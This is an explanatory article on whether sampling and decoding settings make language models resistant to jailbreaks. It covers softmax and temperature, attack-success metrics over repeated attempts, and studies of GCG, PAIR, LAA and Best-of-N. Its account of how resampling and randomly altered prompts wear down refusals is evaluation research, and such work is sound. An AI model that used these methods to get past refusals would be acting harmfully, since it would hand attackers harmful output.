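# Do sampling and decoding settings protect language models against adversarial prompts?

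## What are decoding settings, adversarial prompts and robustness?

A large language model writes by repeatedly estimating how likely each possible next piece of text is. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one. Decoding settings are the rules the decoder follows, and developers mostly use them to trade variety against predictability. They also matter for safety, because the same model given the same dangerous request may refuse on one run and comply on the next. An adversarial prompt is an input written or optimised to make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. If some decoding settings made such prompts fail, they would be a much cheaper defence than retraining the model, because developers would only have to change a number. Whether they do depends partly on experimental results and partly on whether a prompt counts as failing if it could succeed when the attacker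 tries again.

### From scores to text

Language models process text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-service assistant with only four possible tokens: look up the order (logit 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0).

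Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. Temperature, written T, is the number that divides every logit beforehand:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the four exponentials are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. They sum to about 19.13, so looking up the order gets 12.18 / 19.13, or 63.7%. Other temperatures give the same four logits a different spread:

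| T | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

A low temperature T concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high T spreads it out. Changing T never changes the tokens' ranking, because dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their order. No token's probability reaches zero while T is above zero. At T = 0.5, denying the request is very rare but still happens about once in 1,300 draws. Lowering the temperature therefore makes an unlikely harmful continuation rarer without ruling it out, but it makes a harmful continuation more certain if that continuation is already the most likely one.

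To sample a token, the decoder lays the probabilities end to end as intervals between 0 and 1, draws a pseudo-random number, and picks the token whose interval contains it. At T = 1, a draw of 0.90 falls in the third interval (0.839 to 0.981), so the assistant asks for clarification. A deterministic algorithm generates the pseudo-random numbers from a starting value called the seed, so the same seed and the same probabilities always produce the same choice.

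Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Users usually request it by setting T = 0. The formula would then divide by zero, so software treats the value as a special case. In principle a greedy decoder always gives the same reply to the same prompt, but commercial services do not quite achieve this. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns in the reference for its API (the interface through which other software sends requests to a model) that results vary somewhat even at a temperature of 0.0. Hydari and Iqbal list possible causes, including how a server batches requests and small differences in numerical routines, which can alter the probabilities before the decoder picks a token.

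Truncated sampling still draws at random, but only from the likeliest tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens, sets the probability of the rest to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. With k = 2 at T = 1, the toy assistant looks up the order 76% of the time and escalates 24% of the time. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.9 keeps three tokens at T = 1 but only two at T = 0.5, because the first two then hold more than 95% of the probability. Truncation can therefore make a token impossible at a given step, which a positive temperature cannot do.

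The decoder appends the chosen token to the text, the model computes new logits, and the process repeats until the reply ends. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and all preceding tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token continuations, and changing one token near the start can lead to a very different reply.

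### Attacks and how researchers score them

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests by changing its weights, the numbers that determine its logits. After this training, if a user requests a phishing email, for example, the tokens that begin a refusal are very likely. A compliant reply is unlikely but usually still has some probability. An adversarial prompt works by raising that probability. Researchers call a successful one a jailbreak.

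People write adversarial prompts by hand or search for them automatically. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of search. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, adjusts a string of tokens at the end of a request to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. "Greedy" here refers to the search, not to greedy decoding. Other attacks use genetic algorithms to evolve prompts that read like ordinary language, or use a second language model to write candidate prompts.

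Somebody or something then has to decide whether the reply is harmful. This judge may be a person, a program that looks for refusal phrases, or another model. Beyer and colleagues use a model that gives each reply a score between 0 (harmless) and 1 (maximally harmful), and they count an attack as successful when the score exceeds 0.5. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a reply that the judge counts as harmful. When the attacker gets k attempts at each request, the measure becomes ASR@k:

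ASR@k = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ max(h(yᵢ₁), …, h(yᵢₖ)) > τ ]

N is the number of requests, yᵢ₁ to yᵢₖ are the k replies to request i, h is the judge's score and τ is the threshold. The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, one harmful reply out of k is enough to count the request as a successful attack. ASR@k therefore never falls as k grows, and an ASR is hard to interpret without knowing k. Beyer and colleagues note that researchers usually judged a single reply, produced by greedy decoding, so k was in effect 1 in much of the literature on attacks.

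The definition of "attempt" also varies. It can mean sampling another reply to the same prompt or trying a new prompt. Beyer and colleagues model an attacker who divides a fixed amount of computation between improving the prompt and sampling more replies to it, so they report success at a given number of queries or a given amount of computation. The second measure is fairer when attacks differ a lot in how much computation they use on each prompt.

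### Who controls the settings, and what the attacker can see

A threat model describes what an attacker knows and can do. For decoding settings, the most basic part is who can choose them, since a setting can protect a model only from people who cannot change it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also runs the decoder, so they can pick any temperature or replace the decoder altogether. Someone using a company's chat app normally cannot do either.

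API users can control some decoding settings, but fewer on recent models. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page still lists a temperature from 0 to 2 and a top-p threshold. It also lists a "logit bias", a number between −100 and 100 that the user can add to a token's logit, which at the extremes can ban the token or force it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* says that model accepts temperature and top-p only when the user has set its reasoning effort to "none", and otherwise returns an error. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for the newer GPT-6.1 Sol shows that it has no "none" setting. Anthropic has restricted the settings further. Older Claude models took a temperature between 0 and 1, but OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, records that the sampling settings disappeared with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration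 guide* requires users to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. On models like these, an attacker cannot try different settings to find a weak one, and the provider can choose settings for safety if any turn out to help.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. An attacker who sees only text learns little more from each attempt than whether the model refused or answered. Token probabilities are much more informative, because they can show that a change to the prompt has made refusal slightly less likely long before the model produces anything harmful. For models that allow it, OpenAI returns the log probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Gradients are more informative still, since they indicate how small changes to the input would change the probability of a chosen output. GCG uses them to decide which tokens to try next, but computing them requires access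 to the model's weights. An attacker without that access can still optimise a prompt against an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one.

The number of attempts is the hardest part to determine. With open weights, only the attacker's hardware and patience limit it. Hosted models have prices and rate limits, though these can be generous. Where a model supports the option, a single request to OpenAI can return up to 128 replies to the same input. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, separate safety classifiers can decline a request to that model, and a declined request still counts against the user's rate limit. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *Model guidance* describes classifiers that check for misuse in cybersecurity and biology while the model is generating its reply. It also asks companies that build on the model to send a stable identifier for each end user,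 which helps OpenAI trace repeated abuse to one person. These controls are not decoding settings, but they affect how many attempts an attacker gets, and an experiment on a hosted model may measure the effects of the classifiers along with those of temperature.

Large numbers of attempts also matter when no individual makes many, because a popular model answers an enormous number of requests. Beyer and colleagues point out that at this scale, even a low probability of harmful output can have serious consequences.

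### Real robustness and shifted success

Suppose that a provider changes its decoding settings and ASR@1 falls from 20% to 2%. That looks like a tenfold improvement. The table gives invented figures for two settings, A and B, that would both produce it:

| Attempts per request | Original setting | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 3% |
| 100 | about 100% | 87% | 4% |
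| 1,000 | about 100% | about 100% | 5% |

Settings A and B can't be distinguished by testing one reply per request, but they differ when an attacker keeps trying. Under setting A, every attempt on every request has a 2% chance of success, so the attacker's overall chance grows with each attempt. The attacker needs about eleven times as many attempts as before to reach the same success rate. Under setting B, the attack works on only a handful of requests. For the others, the chance of success is zero or too small to show up in a thousand attempts, so the overall success rate stays low.

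Setting A is a case of shifted success, meaning that it changes how many tries an attack needs, or which prompts work, without making the model truly more robust. For example, a prompt that an attacker tuned against greedy decoding may stop working once the provider starts sampling at T = 1. If the attacker searches again under the new setting and soon finds another prompt that works just as well, the model is as easy to break as it was before.

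Robustness means a lower success rate for an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, even over many attempts and with an acceptable loss of usefulness. The usefulness condition excludes settings that stop attacks only by ruining the model's output. For example, as T grows without limit, every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely, so the model produces noise and is useless even though its ASR is practically zero.

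The line between the two is not perfectly sharp, because "many" has no fixed value and delay can be useful. If a provider reliably cut off every attacker after ten attempts, attackers would succeed on 18% of requests under setting A, compared with 89% under the original setting. That is a real benefit, but it depends on the cut-off as much as on the decoder. An attacker with ten accounts would have a hundred attempts, and would succeed on 87% of requests even under setting A.

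## Does changing the temperature change how often attacks succeed?

Temperature acts on every token of a reply, but its effect on refusals is easiest to see with a single token. Suppose that a model facing a harmful request has only two options, "refuse" and "comply", and that its choice settles the rest of the reply. The softmax formula then reduces to

P(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(g / T))

where g is the gap, meaning the number of logits by which "refuse" leads. With a gap of 4, the model complies about 0.03% of the time at T = 0.5, 1.8% at T = 1 and 11.9% at T = 2. Smaller gaps, or a lead for "comply", give different patterns:

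| Decoding | "Refuse" leads by 4 | "Refuse" leads by 2 | "Comply" leads by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| T = 1 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| T = 2 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 73.1% |

The formula depends only on the ratio g / T, so an adversarial prompt that halves the gap has the same effect as doubling the temperature. If a provider lowers T from 1 to 0.5, compliance falls from 1.8% to 0.03%, but an attacker who finds a prompt with a gap of 2 instead of 4 raises compliance back to 1.8%.

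In a simplified case where the model chooses between a "refuse" token and a "comply" token, lowering the temperature makes the more likely token even more likely, so it protects the model only when "refuse" is already the more likely one. Raising the temperature moves both probabilities closer to 50%, so attacks that usually succeed would succeed less often, and attacks that usually fail would succeed more often.

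### How closely real models follow the rule

Real replies have hundreds of tokens, and a model that starts to comply can still refuse a sentence later, so the two-token formula might get the size of the effect wrong. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) tested a similar formula, p(T) = p(1)^(1/T), which is nearly the same as the two-token formula when the per-attempt probability p is small. Under this formula, halving the temperature squares the probability, and doubling the temperature takes its square root.

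Biroli worked with open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and added random noise to their internal representation of each harmful request. Each noisy version was a new attack, and Biroli sampled many replies to it. To test the effect of temperature, Biroli repeated this on 100 requests at five temperatures. Lowering the temperature reduced attack success and raising it increased success, but both effects were smaller than the simple rule predicted.

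A better fit came from splitting the barrier to a harmful reply into two parts:

p = exp(−α − η / T)

Temperature affects only η, the part of the barrier that varies from one noisy version to the next. The other part, α, is fixed for a given request. With a total barrier of 4, p is 1.8% at T = 1. Between T = 0.5 and T = 2, p rises from 0.03% to 13.5% if temperature affects the whole barrier, but only from 0.25% to 5.0% if half of it is fixed. Biroli estimated α from the T = 1 data alone and predicted success at the four other temperatures with between an eighth and a quarter of the simple rule's error.

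The fixed part differs a lot between models, averaging 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 2.68 for Gemma-2-9B-it. For a typical request, Biroli's fitted values imply that going from T = 0.5 to T = 2 would raise the average success rate of an attempt from about 4% to 14% on the Llama model, but only from 3.8% to 5.7% on the Gemma model. Two models that look about equally safe at one temperature can therefore respond quite differently when it changes. The fixed part also varies with training, averaging 0.56 in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 2.14 in the instruction-tuned version.

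These percentages count replies that an automated judge flagged as harmful, but in a blind human audit of replies from one of the Qwen models, only 14% of the flagged replies were really harmful. The comparison between temperatures is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages themselves. Biroli also tested only random changes to a request, and the model does not cover attacks that optimise a prompt step by step.

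### What happens to the average

In 2023 Huang, Gupta and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, attacked models by changing their decoding settings. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) cites that work as showing that changing the temperature alone can be a successful attack. In its own experiments, raising the temperature also increased success, even with the requests unchanged. Adding random changes to the requests on top of sampling mostly made the attack less effective, although deleting random characters raised success further against Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3.

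GPT-4 behaved differently in the same period. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) used greedy decoding in its main experiment, then reran the three strongest attacks at T = 1 with five replies per prompt. The attacks succeeded 84%, 76% and 74% of the time. Their ranking and success rates were qualitatively the same as with greedy decoding. This roughly matches the two-token example, because with attacks this strong "comply" is already more likely on most requests, and sampling changes the outcome only some of the time.

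Some experiments on decoding settings also change the number of attempts. *Q-resafe* (2025), a paper mainly about the safety of compressed models, describes generating 49 replies to each request under different temperatures, top-k values and top-p thresholds. If one harmful reply is enough to count as a success, the attacker has had 49 attempts, and a high score may be due more to the number of attempts than to the settings. The same paper gives an example in which Llama-2-7B-chat refused at T = 0.9 and complied at T = 0.7. A lower temperature isn't automatically safer for a given request, but with one reply at each temperature, the difference could just as well be due to chance.

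Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, compared T = 0 with T = 0.7 on models based on Llama and on Mistral, holding everything else fixed and averaging over five random seeds. Every Llama-based configuration had a higher average harmfulness score at the higher temperature, but they could not discern any effect for the Mistral-based models. Since the requests and procedure were the same, the difference between the two groups must come from the models or from how they were tuned.

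The attack matters as well. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tried three attacks on Llama-2-7B at several temperatures:

- LAA, which uses token log probabilities to tune its prompt, rose from 2% success at T = 0 to 20% at T = 1.
- PAIR, in which a second language model writes and refines the prompts, showed no clear trend. Its success stayed between 0% and 18% throughout, which leaves little to interpret.
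- AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts from handwritten ones, gave similar results at T = 0 whatever personality the system prompt assigned to the model. Those results spread apart as the temperature rose.

The LAA result is a tenfold increase, but most of the experiments use 50 requests, and in a set that size the increase is from one success to ten. The two-token formula can also easily produce such an increase. If "refuse" leads by 1.4 logits, the model always refuses under greedy decoding but complies 20% of the time at T = 1. Park and colleagues also suggest that the attack relies partly on the randomness of decoding, and they point out that its inventors reported their results at T = 1. Testing LAA on this model with greedy decoding therefore makes the model look considerably safer than it would be under ordinary sampling.

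Llama-2-7B was also an unusual target, because LAA already succeeded on at least 88% of requests at T = 0 against five of the other six models that Park and colleagues attacked. A higher temperature could have raised those rates only slightly, and might have lowered them. Changing the system prompt also had a larger effect than changing the temperature. When the system prompt told Llama-2-7B to be conscientious and orderly, LAA's success rate rose from 2% to 58% with T still at 0.

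The main evidence against a general temperature effect comes from Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026). They ran four attacks on five open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The attacks were PAIR, a related tree-search attack called TAP, the multi-turn attack Crescendo, and Best-of-N, which randomly alters a request until a version works. Changing the target model's temperature when they tested the finished prompts moved the attack success rate by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. Different attacks succeeded most often at different temperatures, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

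They also varied the temperature while the attacks were still searching for prompts. This made no systematic difference for the models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. For the 70-billion-parameter model, attack success rose mildly with temperature, by up to 18 points. They concluded that researchers comparing attacks don't need to report the target's temperature at evaluation, because other choices matter more. For instance, changing the judge's temperature moved the attack success rate by as much as 54 points.

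That advice goes further than the data can support. Monteuuis and colleagues describe a set of 10 requests in one place, but their formula for confidence intervals assumes 1,000. With 10 requests, a single changed outcome is worth 10 points. Even five runs per request would give only 50 outcomes, and a change of 18 points would be nine of them. An effect as large as the one Park and colleagues found for LAA would be hard to detect. "At most 18 points" is also only an upper bound, which doesn't show that the change is zero. If a provider's model fails on 2% of requests, an 18-point increase would raise that to 20%.

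The design may also explain why the direction of the effect varied. In the standard version of these attacks, the search accepts a prompt once it has produced a reply that the judge classifies as harmful. The prompts in the final test have therefore already worked at least once, and for many of them compliance is probably the model's most likely response. PAIR's success rate was as high as 96%. Raising the temperature makes such prompts less reliable but lets some weaker ones succeed, so the overall success rate can rise or fall. LAA on Llama-2-7B started at 2%, with refusal the most likely response to nearly every request, so its rate could hardly fall.

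So the two findings are compatible, and they show that no single number describes the effect of temperature across models and attacks. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small or medium-sized open models, and the only commercial model tested was GPT-4 in 2023.

### Individual answers change more than the average

An unchanged average can hide a lot of movement underneath. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, looked at individual requests, sending 876 of them to four open models. The requests were plainly harmful ones from two standard collections, with no jailbreak wrapped around them. At each of four temperatures Larsen generated five replies with different seeds, 70,080 in all, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request "flips" at a given temperature if its five replies don't all receive the same label. The table shows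 the share of requests that flipped:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| T = 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Flips became more common with temperature in every model, though Qwen 3 levelled off early. The rate of full compliance, however, was lowest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature (T = 1). That setting would look the safest if judged by compliance alone, even though the models' answers were at or near their least consistent there. Larsen suspects that some replies at T = 1 were too incoherent to help anybody, which would lower compliance without making the models more robust.

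Some requests flipped even at T = 0, probably in part because small numerical differences stop greedy decoding from being perfectly repeatable. Llama 3.1 produced identical text across all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. An inconsistent judge accounts for some of the remaining flips.

Not every change of label is a safety failure either. Across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, 24.9% of requests changed label at least once on average. If partial compliance counts as refusal, the figure drops to 11.4%. Requests involving copyright were by far the least stable, with fewer than 16 of the 20 replies agreeing for 89.3% of them. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. Much of the variation occurs where the models have no clear boundary between answering and refusing, so the table does not measure the share of dangerous requests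 that a model sometimes answers.

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that found the same split between averages and individual decisions. Prasad and Pal tested nine models from six families at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They also varied the numerical precision of the weights, because many people run models compressed to lower precision. They collected about 322,000 replies, roughly 2,000 for each combination, and had a panel of six models judge them. Average ASR sometimes changed only modestly with temperature, while their measure of decision instability (DFR) reached 53.0% at T = 1, an extreme value from the more vulnerable models. Low precision and high temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects.

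Whether an attack succeeds can change even without random sampling. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) used greedy decoding throughout and compared three small chat models with 8-bit copies of themselves, which are almost indistinguishable from the originals in ordinary use. Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let each model continue. The judge's label differed between the original and the copy on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests. These changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so the overall rates of harmful replies moved by about one percentage point at most, which is within the margin of error. Running the same weights twice gave identical text, so hardware noise did not cause the changes. Kaya argues that many of these replies are close to the boundary between complying and refusing, where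 a slight difference in the model changes an early token and therefore the rest of the reply.

Temperature can do the same on a larger scale. Consider an invented set of 100 adversarial prompts. For 10 of them, "comply" leads "refuse" by 1 logit, and for the other 90, "refuse" leads by 3.5. Under greedy decoding, the same 10 prompts always succeed, for a success rate of 10%. At T = 1, those 10 succeed 73% of the time and the other 90 succeed 2.9% of the time, so the average success rate, which is the usual measure, barely changes, at 9.9%. But if someone samples five replies to every prompt, about 20 of the 100 prompts will give mixed results, and an attacker who needs only one harmful reply out of the five will succeed on about 22 prompts instead of 10.

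## What happens when the attacker can ask again?

Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two independent attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case the attacker succeeds at least once:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the attacker succeeds 9.6% of the time with 10 attempts, 63% with 100 and 99.3% with 500. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which is close to e^(−pk) when p is small, so the attacker's chance of success depends almost entirely on the product of p and k. An even chance of success takes about 0.69 / p attempts, or 69 when p = 1%, and a 95% chance takes about 3 / p, or 300. A setting that cuts p to a tenth multiplies both numbers by ten, but unless p is exactly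 zero, the chance of success still approaches 100% as the attacker keeps trying.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same. Sampling fresh replies to one prompt in separate conversations fits these assumptions well, but greedy decoding doesn't, because a second attempt mostly repeats the first. The value of p can also change between attempts, falling if the provider suspends suspicious accounts and rising if the attacker learns from each refusal.

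### One average, many possible risks

An evaluation normally covers many requests, and each has its own p. Take 100 requests with an ASR@1 of 1%. If every request has p = 1%, ASR@100 is about 63%. If one request has p = 100% and the other 99 have p = 0, ASR@100 is 1%, and further attempts don't raise it. Settings A and B in the earlier table differed in the same way.

For a given average, the defender does worst when all requests have the same p. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply and then flattens, so a small increase in p helps the attacker much more on a hard request than on an easy one. Putting the average p into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on ASR@k, and the true figure can be far lower.

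The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, which is 13 times the single-attempt rate. If every case had p = 4.7%, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The first prediction is close and the second is far too high, which suggests that some cases were much harder than others.

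### Ten thousand attempts per request

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how well repeated attempts worked against the leading models of the time. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and randomly changed the letters and capitalisation while keeping each request readable. Each attempt used a newly altered version, and the model sampled at T = 1. They repeated each request until the model gave a harmful reply or they reached 10,000 attempts. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the researchers checked the apparent successes by hand.

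When each request was sent once, unaltered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful reply to one of 159 requests (0.6%), and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave none. With up to 10,000 altered attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 78% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50% against Gemini 1.5 Pro, 89% against GPT-4o, and 52% against a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, a training-based defence meant to interrupt harmful replies as the model forms them.

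Many requests needed far fewer attempts. A hundred attempts were enough for 41% of all requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A 100-attempt run against GPT-4o reached a 50% success rate, and Hughes and colleagues put its cost at $9.

Success grew much faster with altered requests than when the researchers sent the original wording 500 times. Each alteration has its own chance of success, so an attacker who sends a new one every time gets the average of those chances on each attempt. Suppose half of the possible alterations have a 2% chance and the other half have none. An attacker who picks one alteration and samples 100 replies to it succeeds 43% of the time, because half the time the chosen alteration never works. An attacker who uses a new alteration for each of the 100 attempts succeeds 63% of the time.

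Few of the altered prompts worked reliably as jailbreaks. When the researchers sent successful prompts another 100 times at T = 1, they got harmful replies only 15% to 46% of the time on average, depending on the model. Many of the original successes must have been partly luck. Some requests were hard to jailbreak on nearly every model. Requests ranked similarly in difficulty across models, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, although the model with circuit breakers matched the others less closely.

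For most models, success followed a simple curve:

−log(ASR@k) = a · k^(−b)

The logarithm is natural, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Hughes and colleagues call the number of attempts N instead of k, hence the name "Best-of-N". When ASR is near 100%, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the share of requests for which every attempt has failed, so the formula describes an attack failure rate that falls as a power of k. The formula is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where b determines the slope and a determines the height.

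Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, published fitted constants for the same data. They give the following curves, with the observed result in the last column:

| Model | a | b | Curve at 100 | Curve at 1,000 | Curve at 10,000 | Observed at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.64 | 0.395 | 55% | 79% | 91% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.44 | 0.312 | 44% | 67% | 82% | 78% |
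| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.30 | 0.256 | 14% | 34% | 55% | 50% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies −log(ASR) by 10^(−b), which is about a half for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hughes and colleagues used this pattern to predict text results at 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, or 4.6 points when they included attacks through images and audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break, so a safety estimate based on them would understate the risk.

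### Why the average falls more slowly than its parts

If each attempt at a request has the same probability p of succeeding, the chance that all k attempts fail falls exponentially with k. A power law falls much more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues found both patterns in the same data, with exponential decay for each request and a power law in the average over requests. They attributed the difference to the number of requests with a very small p.

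An invented dataset of 31 requests shows how this works. Suppose that 16 requests have p = 10%, 8 have 1%, 4 have 0.1%, 2 have 0.01% and 1 has 0.001%. Failure on every request decays exponentially, but the expected share of unbroken requests falls like this:

| Attempts per request | Still unbroken |
|---|---|
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 5.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015% |

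Ten attempts break most of the requests with p = 10% and few of the others. A hundred attempts break nearly all of that group and most of the requests with p = 1%. After k attempts, the unbroken requests are mainly those with p below about 1/k. The number of requests halves with each tenfold decrease in p, so making ten times as many attempts leaves roughly half as many unbroken, or somewhat fewer. The unbroken count drops sharply in the last row because the dataset contains no requests with p below 0.001%.

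With a continuous spread of probabilities f(p), the average failure rate after k attempts is approximately

1 − ASR@k ≈ ∫ e^(−pk) f(p) dp

For large k, e^(−pk) is negligible except where p is close to zero, so only the shape of f near zero matters. If f(p) is about C · p^(b−1) there, the integral is about C · Γ(b) · k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. Schaeffer and colleagues proved this, and also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if f does near p = 0. A smaller b means that more requests have p near zero, so the attacker progresses more slowly.

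Without that pile-up there is no power law. If all requests have the same p, or if no p is below some positive minimum, the average failure rate also decays exponentially. This explains an exception in the original experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model whose success rate grew faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within its budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the fall in the average failure rate.

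The data depart slightly from the theory, because Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success and sent attempts in batches of 60, so the attempts weren't strictly independent. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this a minor correction. A more important uncertainty is why the requests vary in difficulty as they do. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that people who design benchmarks deliberately choose tasks that are neither all easy nor all hard, and that researchers are more likely to notice and report a neat power law. If so, b depends partly on the list of requests, and the same model with the same settings could have a different curve on another list.

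### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Someone testing a decoding setting would rather not sample 1,000 replies to every request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by assuming that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters:

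f(p) ∝ p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1)

(This α is unrelated to the fixed barrier in Biroli's temperature formula.) The average of p, and therefore ASR@1, is α / (α + β). Averaging (1 − p)^k over the distribution gives an exact failure rate and a simple approximation for large k:

1 − ASR@k = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)] ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · k^(−α)

The result is again a power law, with α as the exponent. Two Beta distributions with an average of 1% fill in the space between the extreme cases of the 100-request example:

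| How p varies across requests | ASR@1 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request at 1% | 1% | 63% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Beta, α = 0.5, β = 49.5 | 1% | 43% | 78% | 93% |
| Beta, α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 1% | 22% | 37% | 50% |
| One request in 100 at 100%, the rest at zero | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Attack success grows faster when α is larger. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but this contradicts their formula.

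Their method starts with n attempts on every request, typically 100. It counts the successes on each one and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The forecast then starts from the measured ASR@n and extends it with the fitted exponent:

1 − ASR@k ≈ (1 − ASR@n) · (n / k)^α

For example, if 30% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, about 9.5% should be unbroken after 1,000.

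Feng and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that takes the observed success rate on each request as its true p and puts it into 1 − (1 − p)^k. The simpler method treats any request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. But a request with p = 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts, and would almost certainly show at least one in 1,000. The Beta model allows for such requests by estimating how many there are from the success rates of the others.

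They tested both methods on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges, making 12 combinations. The Beta forecasts of ASR@1000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for the simpler method. The Beta method's largest average error in any combination was 6.05 points, for randomly altered requests to GPT-4.1-mini, where the true figure was 88.6%, the Beta forecast 82.5% and the simpler forecast 67.0%. With 40 requests, its average error rose only moderately, to 2.9 points.

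The same experiments show that the ranking of two attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random alterations had a lower ASR@1 than ADV-LLM, an attack in which a specially trained model writes text to add to the request. By 15 attempts the random alterations were ahead, and at 1,000 they succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM, according to one of the judges. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also reports that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the order of two attacks. The ranking of decoding settings could reverse in the same way, so a setting with a lower ASR@1 than another might have a higher ASR@1000.

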